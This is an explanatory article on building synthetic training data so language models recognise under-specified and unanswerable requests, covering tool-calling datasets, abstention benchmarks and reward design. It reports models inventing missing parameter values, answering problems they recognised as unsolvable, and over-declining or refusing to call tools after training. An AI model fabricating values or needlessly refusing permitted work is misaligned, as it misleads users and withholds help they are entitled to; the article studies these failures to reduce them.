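# Synthetic training data for teaching language models to recognise unanswerable and under-specified requests

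## What are unanswerable and under-specified requests, and why train models to recognise them?

An under-specified request lacks a detail that an AI assistant needs and the user could supply, such as the date for a restaurant booking. An unanswerable request asks for something the assistant has no means of doing or finding out, whatever the user adds. Language models often give fluent replies to both, inventing the missing detail or giving an answer that nothing supports. Researchers therefore train models on examples in which the right reply is to ask for the missing detail or say that the request can't be fulfilled. Other language models write most of these examples, which is why the data is called synthetic.

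### One tool and four behaviours

Many assistants act through tools, which are ordinary software such as a booking system or a database. A developer gives the model a tool specification that lists the tool's parameters and marks which are required. To use the tool, the model writes a line of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each parameter. Other software intercepts that line, runs the tool and passes back the result, which the model turns into a reply. Nothing in this loop checks where a value came from, so a date that the model made up goes into the booking system the same way as one that the user typed.

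Suppose an assistant has a single tool, `book_table`, with three required parameters (restaurant, date and party size) and one optional parameter, seating (such as the terrace or a quiet corner). *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a dataset about deciding whether to call a tool, distinguishes four behaviours, each of which is right for some request to this assistant.

| Request | Right behaviour | Why |
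|---|---|---|
| "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March." | Call the tool | All three required values are there |
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March." | Ask a follow-up question | The party size is missing |
| "Cancel my table at the Anchor." | Say that one is unable | The assistant has no tool for cancelling |
| "Do I have to choose where we sit?" | Answer directly | The specification lists seating as optional |

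Whether a request is complete and answerable depends on the conversation and the available tools as well as its wording. If the user mentioned earlier that four people are coming, "Book the Anchor on 14 March" is complete, and a question about party size only wastes time. "For me and my parents" means a party of three, though it contains no number. If the user doesn't mention seating, the model has no reason to ask, because the tool works without it. And if the developer adds a tool for cancelling, the request in the third row is no longer unanswerable. Writers of training examples have to take all this into account, because each example includes an answer key, the behaviour that counts as correct for it.

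### Missing, impossible and harmful requests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back from answering when they should, separates under-specified from unanswerable requests by whether more detail from the user would help. A question whose answer nobody knows stays unanswerable whatever the user adds, while a question with an underspecified context becomes answerable once the missing context is supplied. In the paper's example of a missing detail, a vet has prescribed a drug dose per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The other categories are questions with a false premise, questions about events after the model's training, subjective questions, and questions whose intent is unclear.

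The distinction affects what the assistant should do next. It can ask how many people a booking is for, but no follow-up question will help if it lacks a cancellation tool. Anthropic tests its models on the two cases separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's system card for its model Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that call for tools the model does not have and another 500 with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder.

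Abstention, in the narrow sense, means saying that one cannot answer, but much of the research uses the word more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues also count clarifying questions and clearly hedged replies, as do Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. A high abstention score in their tests therefore does not show whether a model asked for the missing detail or only said that it could not answer.

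Requests that a model should refuse for safety are a separate category. "Book the Anchor for sixty on 14 March under a false name, so that they lose the night's takings" has every required value, and the call would go through, but the model should decline because of the harm. Kirichenko and colleagues left such prompts out of their benchmark because they wanted to measure how models handle uncertainty, not whether they comply with a policy. There is some evidence that abstaining under uncertainty and refusing for safety are also separate inside the model. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained models to abstain on problems with a missing premise and found that their safety refusals stayed intact.

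### How training changes the behaviour

Developers mostly use three methods to shape how a model responds to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests paired with the replies it should give, and adjust its weights to make those replies more probable. One example might pair "Book the Anchor on 14 March" with "For how many people?". Preference optimisation uses a better and a worse reply to the same request, and adjusts the weights to favour the better one. For the booking request, the worse reply could be a call to `book_table` with a party size of two, which the user never specified.

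The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but it also rewards guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model that would be right with probability *p* gets an average score of *p* by answering and 0 by declining, so answering is the better strategy even when *p* is small.

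Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a middle outcome. Success earns 1, a safe fallback such as declining earns *c*, and an error earns 0, with *c* somewhere between. Declining now pays whenever *p* is below *c*. On paper this settles the problem, but standard algorithms handled it badly. In a maze task with an easy exit as the fallback, every value of *c* from 0.3 upwards that they tried soon produced a model that took the exit each time and never attempted the maze. The cause is that the training signal shrinks as one outcome absorbs nearly all the probability, so a model that always declines receives almost no push back towards trying. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with an objective that keeps the signal alive:

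(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error))

On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

That result concerns problems that have an answer but may be too hard for the model. If a booking request leaves out the party size, even a more capable model can't work out the number. A scoring program can reward "For how many people?" only if someone has recorded that asking was right, so this method also depends on labelled examples.

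### What models do with such requests

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets. They report over 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that figure probably includes the answerable questions mixed in as a control, since a public implementation of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, has 39,558 samples in total. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators in 88% of a checked sample. The main measure was recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained. The best average recall was 0.71. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion.

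The finding that drew most attention was that models became worse at abstaining after reasoning fine-tuning, which trains them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Abstention recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models. It fell from 0.71 to 0.43 between Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version s1.1, and from 0.66 to 0.46 between Llama 3.3 70B and a version that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Two pairs is a small sample, but Tsvilodub and colleagues later compared six pairs from different model families and again found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions.

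It is less clear that reinforcement learning itself is the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 family of models, using checkpoints published after each stage of training. The reinforcement learning stage, which used a checkable reward, lowered average recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the larger. On questions with an underspecified context, the smaller model's recall dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data held too few such questions. They did not test this by adding some, but it is the most direct argument in their paper for making more examples.

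Models often seem to recognise that a problem is unanswerable but answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained correctly. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Li and Gu report that Qwen3-4B made up an answer more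 than 40% of the time after explicitly stating that a premise was missing.

If the models already detect the gap, an instruction might be enough. Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B in two sentences to answer what was answerable and abstain otherwise, and its accuracy on unanswerable problems rose from 47.0% to 74.8%. Ten training updates on a single problem, about a payphone call with the opening rate left out, raised it to 86.1% without any instruction, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. This is a strong result for small models on exam-style questions. It is unclear whether one example would also teach a model to ask for a missing detail such as a party size, because Li and Gu trained the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that had the two-sentence instruction, and that instruction mentions only answering and abstaining.

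Results for the newest models are mixed. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test in which models answer questions about land change from satellite images, includes 12 questions that the evidence cannot settle, each run three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 and declined only 4.2% of the time on questions that required recognising something in the images. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 but also declined 38.8% of the time on the recognition questions, mostly without having looked at an image.

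Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a sharper example of the same problem in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" among the options, and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63.0%. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The questions are obscure, so a model that abstains when the correct option is present may not know the answer. Even so, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model can tell whether the correct option is there.

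Models ask for clarification less often than they decline to answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer for varied users who leave some of their requirements unstated. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of information tasks. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something already stated.

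Models also still invent missing values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, cites an earlier test in which models that lacked a required value tended to fabricate a plausible one instead of asking. In *SilentProbe* (2026), models called a real web service with twenty parameters, including some whose values they had no way of knowing. Two models filled in such a parameter in every call, and five never did. This wide spread suggests that the fault is not inherent to language models and that training can remove it.

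### Why the examples are synthetic

Ross and colleagues observed that most public datasets for tool calling had many examples in which the model has tools and calls one, but far fewer in which it has tools and should not call any. They thought this was probably why models of the time were too eager to call tools and seldom admitted that they could not help. Logs of real conversations could help correct the imbalance, since people do leave details out of their requests, but the companies that hold these logs rarely publish them, and they are full of private information such as names, addresses and plans. Logs also record only what the assistant did, which may have been to invent a missing date, so somebody would still have to supply the correct responses.

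A language model can write many of the unanswerable and under-specified requests that training data lacks. For example, a model told to remove the party size from a complete booking request produces an under-specified request whose correct label is known in advance.

Before such models were available, people did this work by hand. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system must find the answer to a question in a paragraph or recognise that it isn't there. Crowdworkers wrote its 53,775 unanswerable questions, for $10.50 an hour and at a suggested pace of seven minutes a paragraph. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. Otherwise, a system could spot the unanswerable questions by crude signs, such as a lack of words shared with the paragraph.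 Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

They also compared the crowdworkers' questions with questions from two simple programs. One program paired existing questions with the wrong paragraph, and the other swapped names, numbers and antonyms. The automatic questions were far easier to detect. The best system of the day, trained and tested on each kind separately, scored 83.0 out of 100 on the wrong-paragraph questions, 89.6 on the swapped ones and 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions.

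## How do you generate a request with a required detail missing?

The most direct method is to delete a detail from a complete request. The complete request, or seed, comes with the tool call that fulfils it, so researchers know in advance what the assistant should ask and what the user would reply. If a language model invented vague requests from scratch, someone would still have to work out what each one lacked.

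Deleting the words that state a required detail doesn't always remove the detail, because the rest of the request or the earlier dialogue may still reveal it.

### When a detail is really missing

Let *R* be the set of parameters a tool requires. The assistant can get their values from the request *q*, the earlier dialogue *h*, and any defaults *d* that apply when the user states no preference. Let *K*(*q*, *h*, *d*) be the set of parameters whose values the assistant can work out from all three together. A seed is complete if *K*(*q*, *h*, *d*) contains every member of *R*.

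To make an under-specified request, a researcher chooses one parameter *r* from *R* and replaces *q* with a new request *q′*. The assistant should ask for *r*, and for nothing else, if both of these hold:

*r* ∉ *K*(*q′*, *h*, *d*)

*R* \ {*r*} ⊆ *K*(*q′*, *h*, *d*)

The assistant must be unable to recover the deleted value but still able to recover all the others. If it can recover the deleted value, the request is still complete and the assistant should call the tool. If it can't recover another required value either, asking for *r* alone is not enough.

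A seed for `book_table`, which requires a restaurant, date and party size, might read, "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March. My parents and brother are visiting." The tool call stored with it gives a party size of 4. Trying to delete that value could have several different results.

| Rewritten request | Can the assistant still work out the party size? | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March. My family is visiting." | No | Ask how many people are coming |
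| "Book the Anchor on 14 March. My parents and brother are visiting." | Yes, three visitors and the user make four | Call the tool |
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March. My family is visiting." (The user said earlier that there would be four of them.) | Yes, from the earlier dialogue | Call the tool |
| "Book the Anchor on 14 March. My family is visiting." (The app has a saved party size of four.) | Yes, from the default | Call the tool |
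| "Book the Anchor. My family is visiting." | No, and the date has gone too | Ask for both |

Only the rewrite in the top row should get the answer key "ask for the party size". To produce it, the generator had to change the sentence about the visitors, which implies the party size without stating it. If a program had only cut the words "for four", a reader could still have worked out the party size from that sentence.

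*StateAlign* (2026), a method for training assistants that use tools over several turns, includes a rewriting prompt that deals with this problem. The generator receives the user's last message, the tool, one parameter and its value. It must remove every mention of the value, along with any alias, code or name that would identify it. One example in the prompt concerns the stock ticker AAPL, which an assistant could easily work out if the word "Apple" stayed in the message. The prompt covers only the last message, though, so an assistant could still work out the ticker if the user named the company earlier.

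In one seed dialogue from *RODS* (2026), a method for making new training dialogues from existing ones, the user asks for information on the stock AAPL. The user then asks for an average of several figures, using "the current details of a stock". According to the answer key, the assistant must ask which stock, and the user replies that it is AAPL. Many people would assume the user meant the stock they had just looked up. A model trained on enough dialogues like this could learn to ask for details it already has.

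### One deletion, step by step

The When2Call dataset is a good example of the whole procedure because Ross and colleagues published their prompts. They took their seeds from two existing collections of requests paired with correct tool calls. They used APIGen, which is itself synthetic, for the training set, and human-written requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calling, for the test set. They used Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, for all the classifying and writing.

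The first step removes seed requests that don't need a tool. Given twelve worked examples, Mixtral sorts each request into one of five categories: public data, calculator, specialised tool, real-time information, or database. A question about the atomic number of oxygen is public data, and one about tomorrow's weather in London needs real-time information. Ross and colleagues kept only requests that a knowledgeable model could not answer by itself. Otherwise the answer key would be open to dispute, since a model that answered without calling a tool or asking a question might be right.

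Next, an ordinary program reads the specification of the tool used in the correct call and picks one required parameter. For the Anchor booking, it might pick the party size. Mixtral then receives the original request and the parameter's name, with instructions to rewrite the request without that detail while keeping the meaning consistent and every other value the same.

Ross and colleagues also ruled out two kinds of wording. The new request must not mention the excluded parameter, which rules out "Book the Anchor on 14 March, party size to be decided". It also must not contain phrases like "a specific location" or "a specific date", which rules out "Book the Anchor on 14 March for a specific number of people". People seldom write such phrases, and a model could learn to ask a question whenever one appeared.

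A separate prompt gives Mixtral the tool specification, the rewritten request and the name of the missing parameter, and has it write the follow-up question. The reply must ask for that parameter in at most 50 words. It may not ask the user to confirm something already stated, mention the format of the answer, or include a tool call. For the Anchor booking, a suitable reply is "How many people should I book for?"

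Mixtral also writes wrong replies, which When2Call needs for its multiple-choice test and for preference optimisation. To get a direct answer, Ross and colleagues tell Mixtral to assume that the assistant knows the answer and to guess any missing information, which is the fault that training is meant to correct.

They apply the procedure only to tools with at least two required parameters, because deleting the sole required value leaves an "empty" question, such as "What is the current stock price?" with no company named. (Elsewhere the paper describes a weaker filter, which excludes only tools with no required parameters.) The test set therefore has 1,062 requests that call for a follow-up question, compared with 1,295 for each of the other two correct behaviours. The rule also excludes some requests that people ordinarily make. If a weather tool requires only a city, for example, the procedure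 never generates "What's the weather tomorrow?"

Splitting the work this way makes the generator's task much easier by reducing it to a simple edit. With a single prompt, the generator would have to read a specification written in JSON, a structured text format, and find the required parameters. It would then match them to the words of the request, choose one, delete it, and write a question asking for it. A mistake at any of these steps could produce a wrong answer key. The generator might delete the user's seating preference, which is optional, and then write a question about it. A program that reads the list of required parameters will not make that mistake.

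Ross and colleagues report that they got the best data by dividing the problem wherever possible and using a detailed list of mistakes to avoid. They judged this by reading about 50 samples of each type after every revision of the prompts. They don't report a comparison with an undivided version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The rewriting prompt bans values for the parameter and mentions of it, but still allows clues from which the assistant could infer the value, so "my parents and brother" could remain in the request. Earlier dialogue can't reveal the value, because each When2Call example has only one user message.

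### Choosing what to remove

People may leave out more than one detail at a time, so *ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of deletions. Its seed examples come from a 60,000-example release of the APIGen data, and many need more than one tool call. For each seed, a program decides at random whether to keep every value, remove one, remove several from the same call, or remove values from several calls. GPT-4o then rewrites the request. The resulting dataset has 35,261 requests, with an average of 1.3 missing values each.

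In the main example, a user wants fried chicken from Uber Eats, delivered to 123 Main Street, and a Lyft ride to the same address. The program marks the food and the ride company for removal. GPT-4o then changes "fried chicken" to "some food" and drops "Lyft". For every parameter, a record stores the wording before and after the change and whether the value was marked for removal. The stored originals later serve as the user's replies and as the values in the final tool calls, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

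The program draws from all the parameters in the call, including optional ones, and removing an optional one usually leaves the request complete. One of the seeds is a request for television titles from two networks, released after 2010 and sorted by date, and the tool has a default for the earliest release date. Without the words "released after 2010", the tool can still run, and the assistant has no reason to ask about dates.

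Zhang and colleagues deal with this by instructing the generator to replace an optional parameter's value with a vaguer expression, such as "released after a certain year", instead of removing it completely. The user then clearly has a year in mind, so asking for it is reasonable. An earlier version of the prompt had neither this rule nor the published version's ban on words like "unspecified" and "unknown".

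The vaguer expressions make the answer key easier to defend, but they are the kind that Ross and colleagues prohibited. One request in the published examples asks about American hospitals "with a specific name". Another asks for the ZIP code of "a certain IP address" and whether "a particular year" is a leap year. People seem unlikely to type these requests. The ZIP code and leap year tools also have only one parameter each, so removing its value leaves a question that is "empty" in Ross and colleagues' sense.

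The hospital example also shows why defaults are difficult to handle automatically. The tool specification lists a default name, "presbyterian", so read literally, it allows the assistant to call the tool without asking and search for Presbyterian hospitals, which the user never mentioned. Another tool in the same data, which fetches news about a football player, has a default player ID of 12994. These defaults look like sample values from the tools' documentation, and no user would want them. In the definition above, *d* should therefore include only defaults that a user would plausibly accept, but a program can't identify those from the specification alone.

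### Writing the question and the reply

Examples in When2Call end with the assistant's question. Training data that continues the conversation also needs the user's reply. Zhang and colleagues create this reply by inserting the stored value into templates, which gives lines such as "The answer is: Lyft."

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, had the generator write the incomplete request, the clarifying question and the reply together. Their seeds are also synthetic: a model first makes up a series of connected tool calls, then writes a user request that would lead to them. For the missing-parameter step, the generator receives the tools, the complete request, its tool calls, and a list of argument values to leave out. It returns a nearly identical request without those values, a short, polite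 question about them, and an answer that supplies them.

In one of their examples, the user wants to know the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan in months, and the user replies, "Sure, that's $8,000 and 60 months." The assistant then calls the tool with all four values. The reply sounds more natural than a template because the generator wrote it to fit the question. The assistant also asks for both missing values at once, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' dialogues it usually asks for one at a time.

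Writing the three parts together does not make the answer key more reliable. The generator writes a question about the down payment because that is on the list of values to leave out, so it may still write the question if it fails to delete the $8,000 from the request. The dialogue will then teach a model to ask for something the user has already said. When2Call has the same weakness, since its second prompt states that the parameter is missing whether or not the rewrite removed it.

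To test this stage of their method, Crouse and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 examples with and without it. Without it, accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn dialogues with a missing parameter fell from 22.0% to 19.0%. But accuracy on ordinary dialogues, where nothing is missing, fell further, from 41.0% to 35.0%. The stage also adds tool calls that return errors and requests for which no suitable tool is available, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing-parameter examples.

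### Checking that the detail was needed

A rewritten request may still contain the value it was meant to omit, or enough clues to infer it. Zhang and colleagues use a program that measures how similar in meaning the original value and its replacement are, and discards the request if the similarity is above 0.95. This should catch a value that GPT-4o left unchanged or barely reworded, but not one that the assistant could infer from the rest of the request, because the program compares only the two expressions.

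Three graduate students also rated 400 of the requests and accepted 95.9% of them. On a five-point scale, the requests scored 4.61 for naturalness but only 4.03 for whether clarification was necessary. The lower score suggests some of the clarifying questions were unnecessary, though an average does not show how many.

Crouse and colleagues test their complete requests more strictly. A model reads the request and predicts the tool calls afresh, and they discard the example if the prediction lacks any of the original argument values. This is meant to confirm that *K* contains everything the calls need, but the prompt for this step also lists values that the calls must include, which weakens the test.

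The same test could work in reverse. If a model that sees only the incomplete request and the earlier dialogue can still fill in the deleted value, the request was never under-specified. Crouse and colleagues do not describe using the test this way. An LLM judge checks their finished conversations for invented or placeholder arguments and for tool calls that don't match what the user wanted, but it is not instructed to check whether the clarifying question was necessary.

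Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, made this check a central part of their method, premise masking. They needed it because they worked with mathematics problems, which have no tool specification to list the required values. The method has four steps:

1. A program splits a problem into sentences and picks out those that contain a digit and are not questions.
2. It chooses one of them at random and deletes it.
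3. A language model judges whether the remaining problem is solvable.
4. If the model judges it unsolvable, the deleted sentence counts as essential, and the shortened problem joins the dataset with the sentence stored alongside. Otherwise the sentence counts as redundant.

Suppose a problem says that Tom is 34 and buys 3 bags of 8 apples, and asks how many apples he bought. If his age is deleted, the judge should still call the problem solvable. If the number of apples per bag is deleted, the total can't be worked out. The judge directly tests whether the missing detail is recoverable, while the tool-calling designs mostly rely on the wording of their prompts for this. Qiu and colleagues also had annotators check a random sample. They made test sets of 865 incomplete problems from GSM8K and 1,130 from MetaMATH, two collections of mathematics problems. For training, they mixed incomplete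 and complete problems in equal numbers.

The accuracy of the answer key depends on the judge, however. If the judge wrongly calls a problem unsolvable, a model trained on the dataset learns to stop when it should have continued. The opposite error does less harm, because the problem is just left out of the incomplete set. The rule about digits also limits what can be removed. A sentence like "Her brother has twice as many" is never a candidate because it contains no digits, however essential it is.

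Premise masking deletes text without having a generator rewrite what remains, so it avoids phrases such as "a certain year", but it can leave an obvious gap. In one published problem, the reader must divide "the same integer" by 3 and by 5 and add the two remainders. No integer has been mentioned before, so the reader can tell from the grammar alone that a sentence is missing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that deletion may introduce such artefacts.

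Their training task is also easier than handling a booking request. A model that notices a gap answers "insufficient information", and the training software then supplies the deleted sentence. The model can earn this part of the reward without identifying the missing fact, whereas an assistant with `book_table` has to ask specifically about the party size.

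## How do you generate a request that cannot be fulfilled?

When a generator deletes the party size from a booking request, the deleted value proves that something is missing, but there is no comparable proof that a request is unanswerable. Labelling "Cancel my table at the Anchor" as a request to decline is correct only if none of the assistant's tools, alone or in combination, can cancel a table and nothing the user adds would help.

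Let *T* be the set of available tools, and let *S*(*T*) be everything the assistant could achieve with those tools, its own knowledge and any details from the user. A request with the goal *g* is unanswerable if

*g* ∉ *S*(*T*)

Showing that a request cannot be fulfilled is harder than showing that it can, because it requires ruling out every possible way of fulfilling it instead of finding one working tool call. The easiest way to be sure is to make the mismatch obvious, but that also makes the example easy for the trained model to recognise.

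### Four ways to make the tools insufficient

The table applies four methods to the restaurant assistant, roughly in order of how hard the examples are for the model.

| Method | Tools offered | Request | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer no tools | None | "Book the Anchor for four on 14 March." | The list of tools is empty |
| Pair at random | `book_table` | "How many yen does a pound buy today?" | The tool is about something else |
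| Remove the right tool | `book_table` and `find_restaurant`, but no longer `cancel_booking` | "Cancel my table at the Anchor." | Neither remaining tool cancels bookings |
| Write a near miss | `book_table` | "Book a bedroom at the Anchor for four on 14 March." | The tool books tables, not bedrooms |

The label "cannot be fulfilled" is most reliable when the model is given no tools, provided that the request really needs one. In When2Call, 258 of the 3,652 test requests and 617 of the 6,000 training examples come with no tools. Ross and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly preferred a tool call 67% of the time when it was given no tools in the multiple-choice test, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so 23% of the time.

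Random pairing also takes little work, because a program can match any request with a tool from another example. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of shuffling in a training set of 1.5 million examples, built from nearly 500 real tool servers (bundles of related tools). Xu and colleagues shuffled the servers' descriptions across examples and generated requests again. They then had models attempt the requests and kept only the attempts with no tool calls.

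This filter checks whether a model made a call, not whether the request could be fulfilled. A model may make no call because it answered from memory or overlooked a suitable tool. The filter also discards any request that led the model to make a wrong call, although such requests would probably be the most useful for training.

One way to generate a request that cannot be fulfilled is to start with one that a known tool can fulfil and remove that tool. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) removed the correct tools from the lists offered in 7,500 APIGen examples and changed the answer key to an empty list, meaning that no tool should be called. In trials with a small model, overall results were best when such examples made up about 10% of the training data.

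*APIGen* (2024) describes 8,000 similar examples. A program removed tools that the correct answer called from some examples, and required parameters from others. In both cases, the new answer was an empty call or a short refusal, so a model trained on these examples could learn to refuse a user who had only forgotten to give the date.

The difficulty of such an example depends on which tools are left. If the list had only one tool, none remain. If the remaining tools come from unrelated fields, the result is much like a random pair.

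Removing a tool also doesn't prove that the request is impossible, since *g* may still belong to *S*(*T*) by another route. If the restaurant assistant had a tool for sending messages, it could write to the Anchor and cancel the table that way. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the request is "What is 1 + 2?" and the only tool available is for multiplication. The answer key is an empty list, which correctly shows that the tool doesn't apply, but any language model can answer 3 without it.

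*ToolMATH* (2026), a test of solving mathematics problems with tools, suggests that models can often solve a problem without the intended tools, by their own reasoning or with other tools. Models had either the intended tools or only distractors, and the gap between the two conditions was often smaller on the main set of problems than on a harder set. Ross and colleagues' first step makes this less likely by discarding requests that a knowledgeable model could answer alone.

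### Near misses

For the unanswerable requests in When2Call, Ross and colleagues wanted questions from the same field as the tool. In their example, an assistant can look up student records, but the user asks for grades. Mixtral is given the tool specification and writes one question that the tool can't answer. The question must concern a specific case, in no more than 10 to 30 words, and include all the necessary information, because a follow-up question might be the right reply if something were missing. Another prompt has Mixtral write the refusal in at most 40 words, treating the question as one the assistant can't answer even if Mixtral can.

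Mixtral has no seed request here, so the answer key depends on its judgement of what the tool can't do. Ross and colleagues write that they asked for a "related" question, but their published prompt contains no such instruction. Mixtral probably stayed close to the subject because the prompt included the tool specification. A manual check of 50 questions found none that were totally unrelated to the tool and none that it could answer, though a model could have partly answered three without any tool. However, Ross and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral very occasionally wrote a question that the tool could answer.

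They contrast these questions with the Irrelevance category in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues. The tools in that category often have little to do with the request. In one item, the user wants the area of a triangle and the tool calculates body mass index.

According to Ross and colleagues, a good score on Irrelevance doesn't predict a good score on When2Call, partly because When2Call's mismatches are subtler. xLAM 7B scored 79.8% on Irrelevance but chose "unable to answer" for only 164 of When2Call's 1,295 unanswerable requests. However, BFCL gives credit for any reply without a tool call, whereas When2Call gives credit only if the model responds that it can't help. Ross and colleagues' published counts can be used to score both tests by BFCL's rule.

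| Model | BFCL Irrelevance: no tool call | When2Call unanswerable: no tool call | When2Call unanswerable: chose "unable to answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM 7B | 79.8% | 75.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.1% | 63.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4% | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% | 20.5% | 3.9% |

By that rule, the When2Call requests were harder for two of the models and easier for the other two. The comparison is rough, because models choose among four replies in When2Call but write their own in BFCL. Still, it suggests that subtler mismatches explain little of xLAM's and Qwen's low scores. Those models mostly avoided calling the tool but then picked the wrong alternative, usually a follow-up question, when no further detail could have made the request possible to fulfil.

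### Why random pairs teach so little

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested the effect of near misses directly. They turned existing tools into templates by replacing each tool's subject with a blank. Filling the blank with a different subject produces a sibling tool, which has the same parameters but a different purpose. For example, a tool that checks whether a Nintendo Switch game is on sale has a sibling that does the same for PlayStation games. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote requests that gave a value for every parameter, and Liu and colleagues paired each request with a sibling of the right tool.

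They chose the subjects by hand so that no tool could fulfil a request meant for a sibling tool. This makes the answer key almost as reliable as one based on a deleted value. The bedroom request in the first table works the same way. "The Anchor", "four" and "14 March" all fit the parameters of `book_table`, so a careless assistant would book a restaurant table for a family that needed bedrooms.

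The five models tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, began a tool call for at most 0.16% of random pairs, but for 10.5% to 41.9% of sibling pairs. When Liu and colleagues added four more parameters to the tools and matching details to the requests, the rate rose as high as 90.4%. They also replaced one parameter with another that the request did not mention, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 53.4% to 23.2%, although the tool was equally useless before and after the change. The models' tool calls evidently depended in part on whether the values in the request fitted the parameters.

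When a request is paired with a random tool, the tool has the wrong purpose and the request's values usually don't fit its parameters either. A model can therefore get nearly every such example right by checking only the subject or whether the values fit, without considering what the tool does. A model that already declines more than 99.8% of random pairs has almost nothing left to learn from them, and training on too many can make it reluctant to call tools at all.

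Easy examples may still be better than none. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) describes a small model adapted to call tools in Tajik. Its developers had filtered out every training conversation in which the assistant had tools but called none, including 15,144 from a single source. After training, accuracy on English requests with irrelevant tools fell from 62.1% to 31.0%. The developers think the filter was the likely cause, but they have not yet tested this by retraining the model with those conversations.

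Sibling pairs seem to be much better training material. On tools from templates that were not in the training data, fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 1.4%. An instruction to point out when no tool could be used lowered the rate only to 19.9%, and one complete worked example of a refusal in the prompt raised it to 63.7%.

The fine-tuning result has a large gap because every request in the test is unanswerable and Liu and colleagues report only wrong calls for the fine-tuned model. A model that never called a tool would get a perfect score. A safer training set would also include each request with a tool that can fulfil it, so that "Book a bedroom at the Anchor for four on 14 March" appears once with `book_table` and once with `book_bedroom`. Liu and colleagues made such minimal pairs to study how models decide internally whether to call a tool.

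### Questions that the documents don't answer

Many assistants answer from documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A question generated to be unanswerable in this setting must have no answer anywhere in the collection.

In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) point out a problem much like that of random pairs. If a test uses general unanswerable questions, the system may decline only because its search found nothing relevant. They therefore generate six categories of requests from the collection the system searches.

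| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Underspecified | Who was Prime Minister in 1956? (No country given) |
| False presupposition | When did the first Disney resort in Georgia open? (There isn't one) |
| Nonsensical | How long would all of Beijing's residents take to walk to Shanghai? |
| Modality-limited | Can you show me a photo of Disney? (The system handles only text) |
| Safety-concerned | How do I disable the seat belt chime in other people's cars? |
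| Out-of-database | A relevant question whose answer is not in the documents |

Peng and colleagues use "unanswerable" broadly, to include under-specified and harmful requests.

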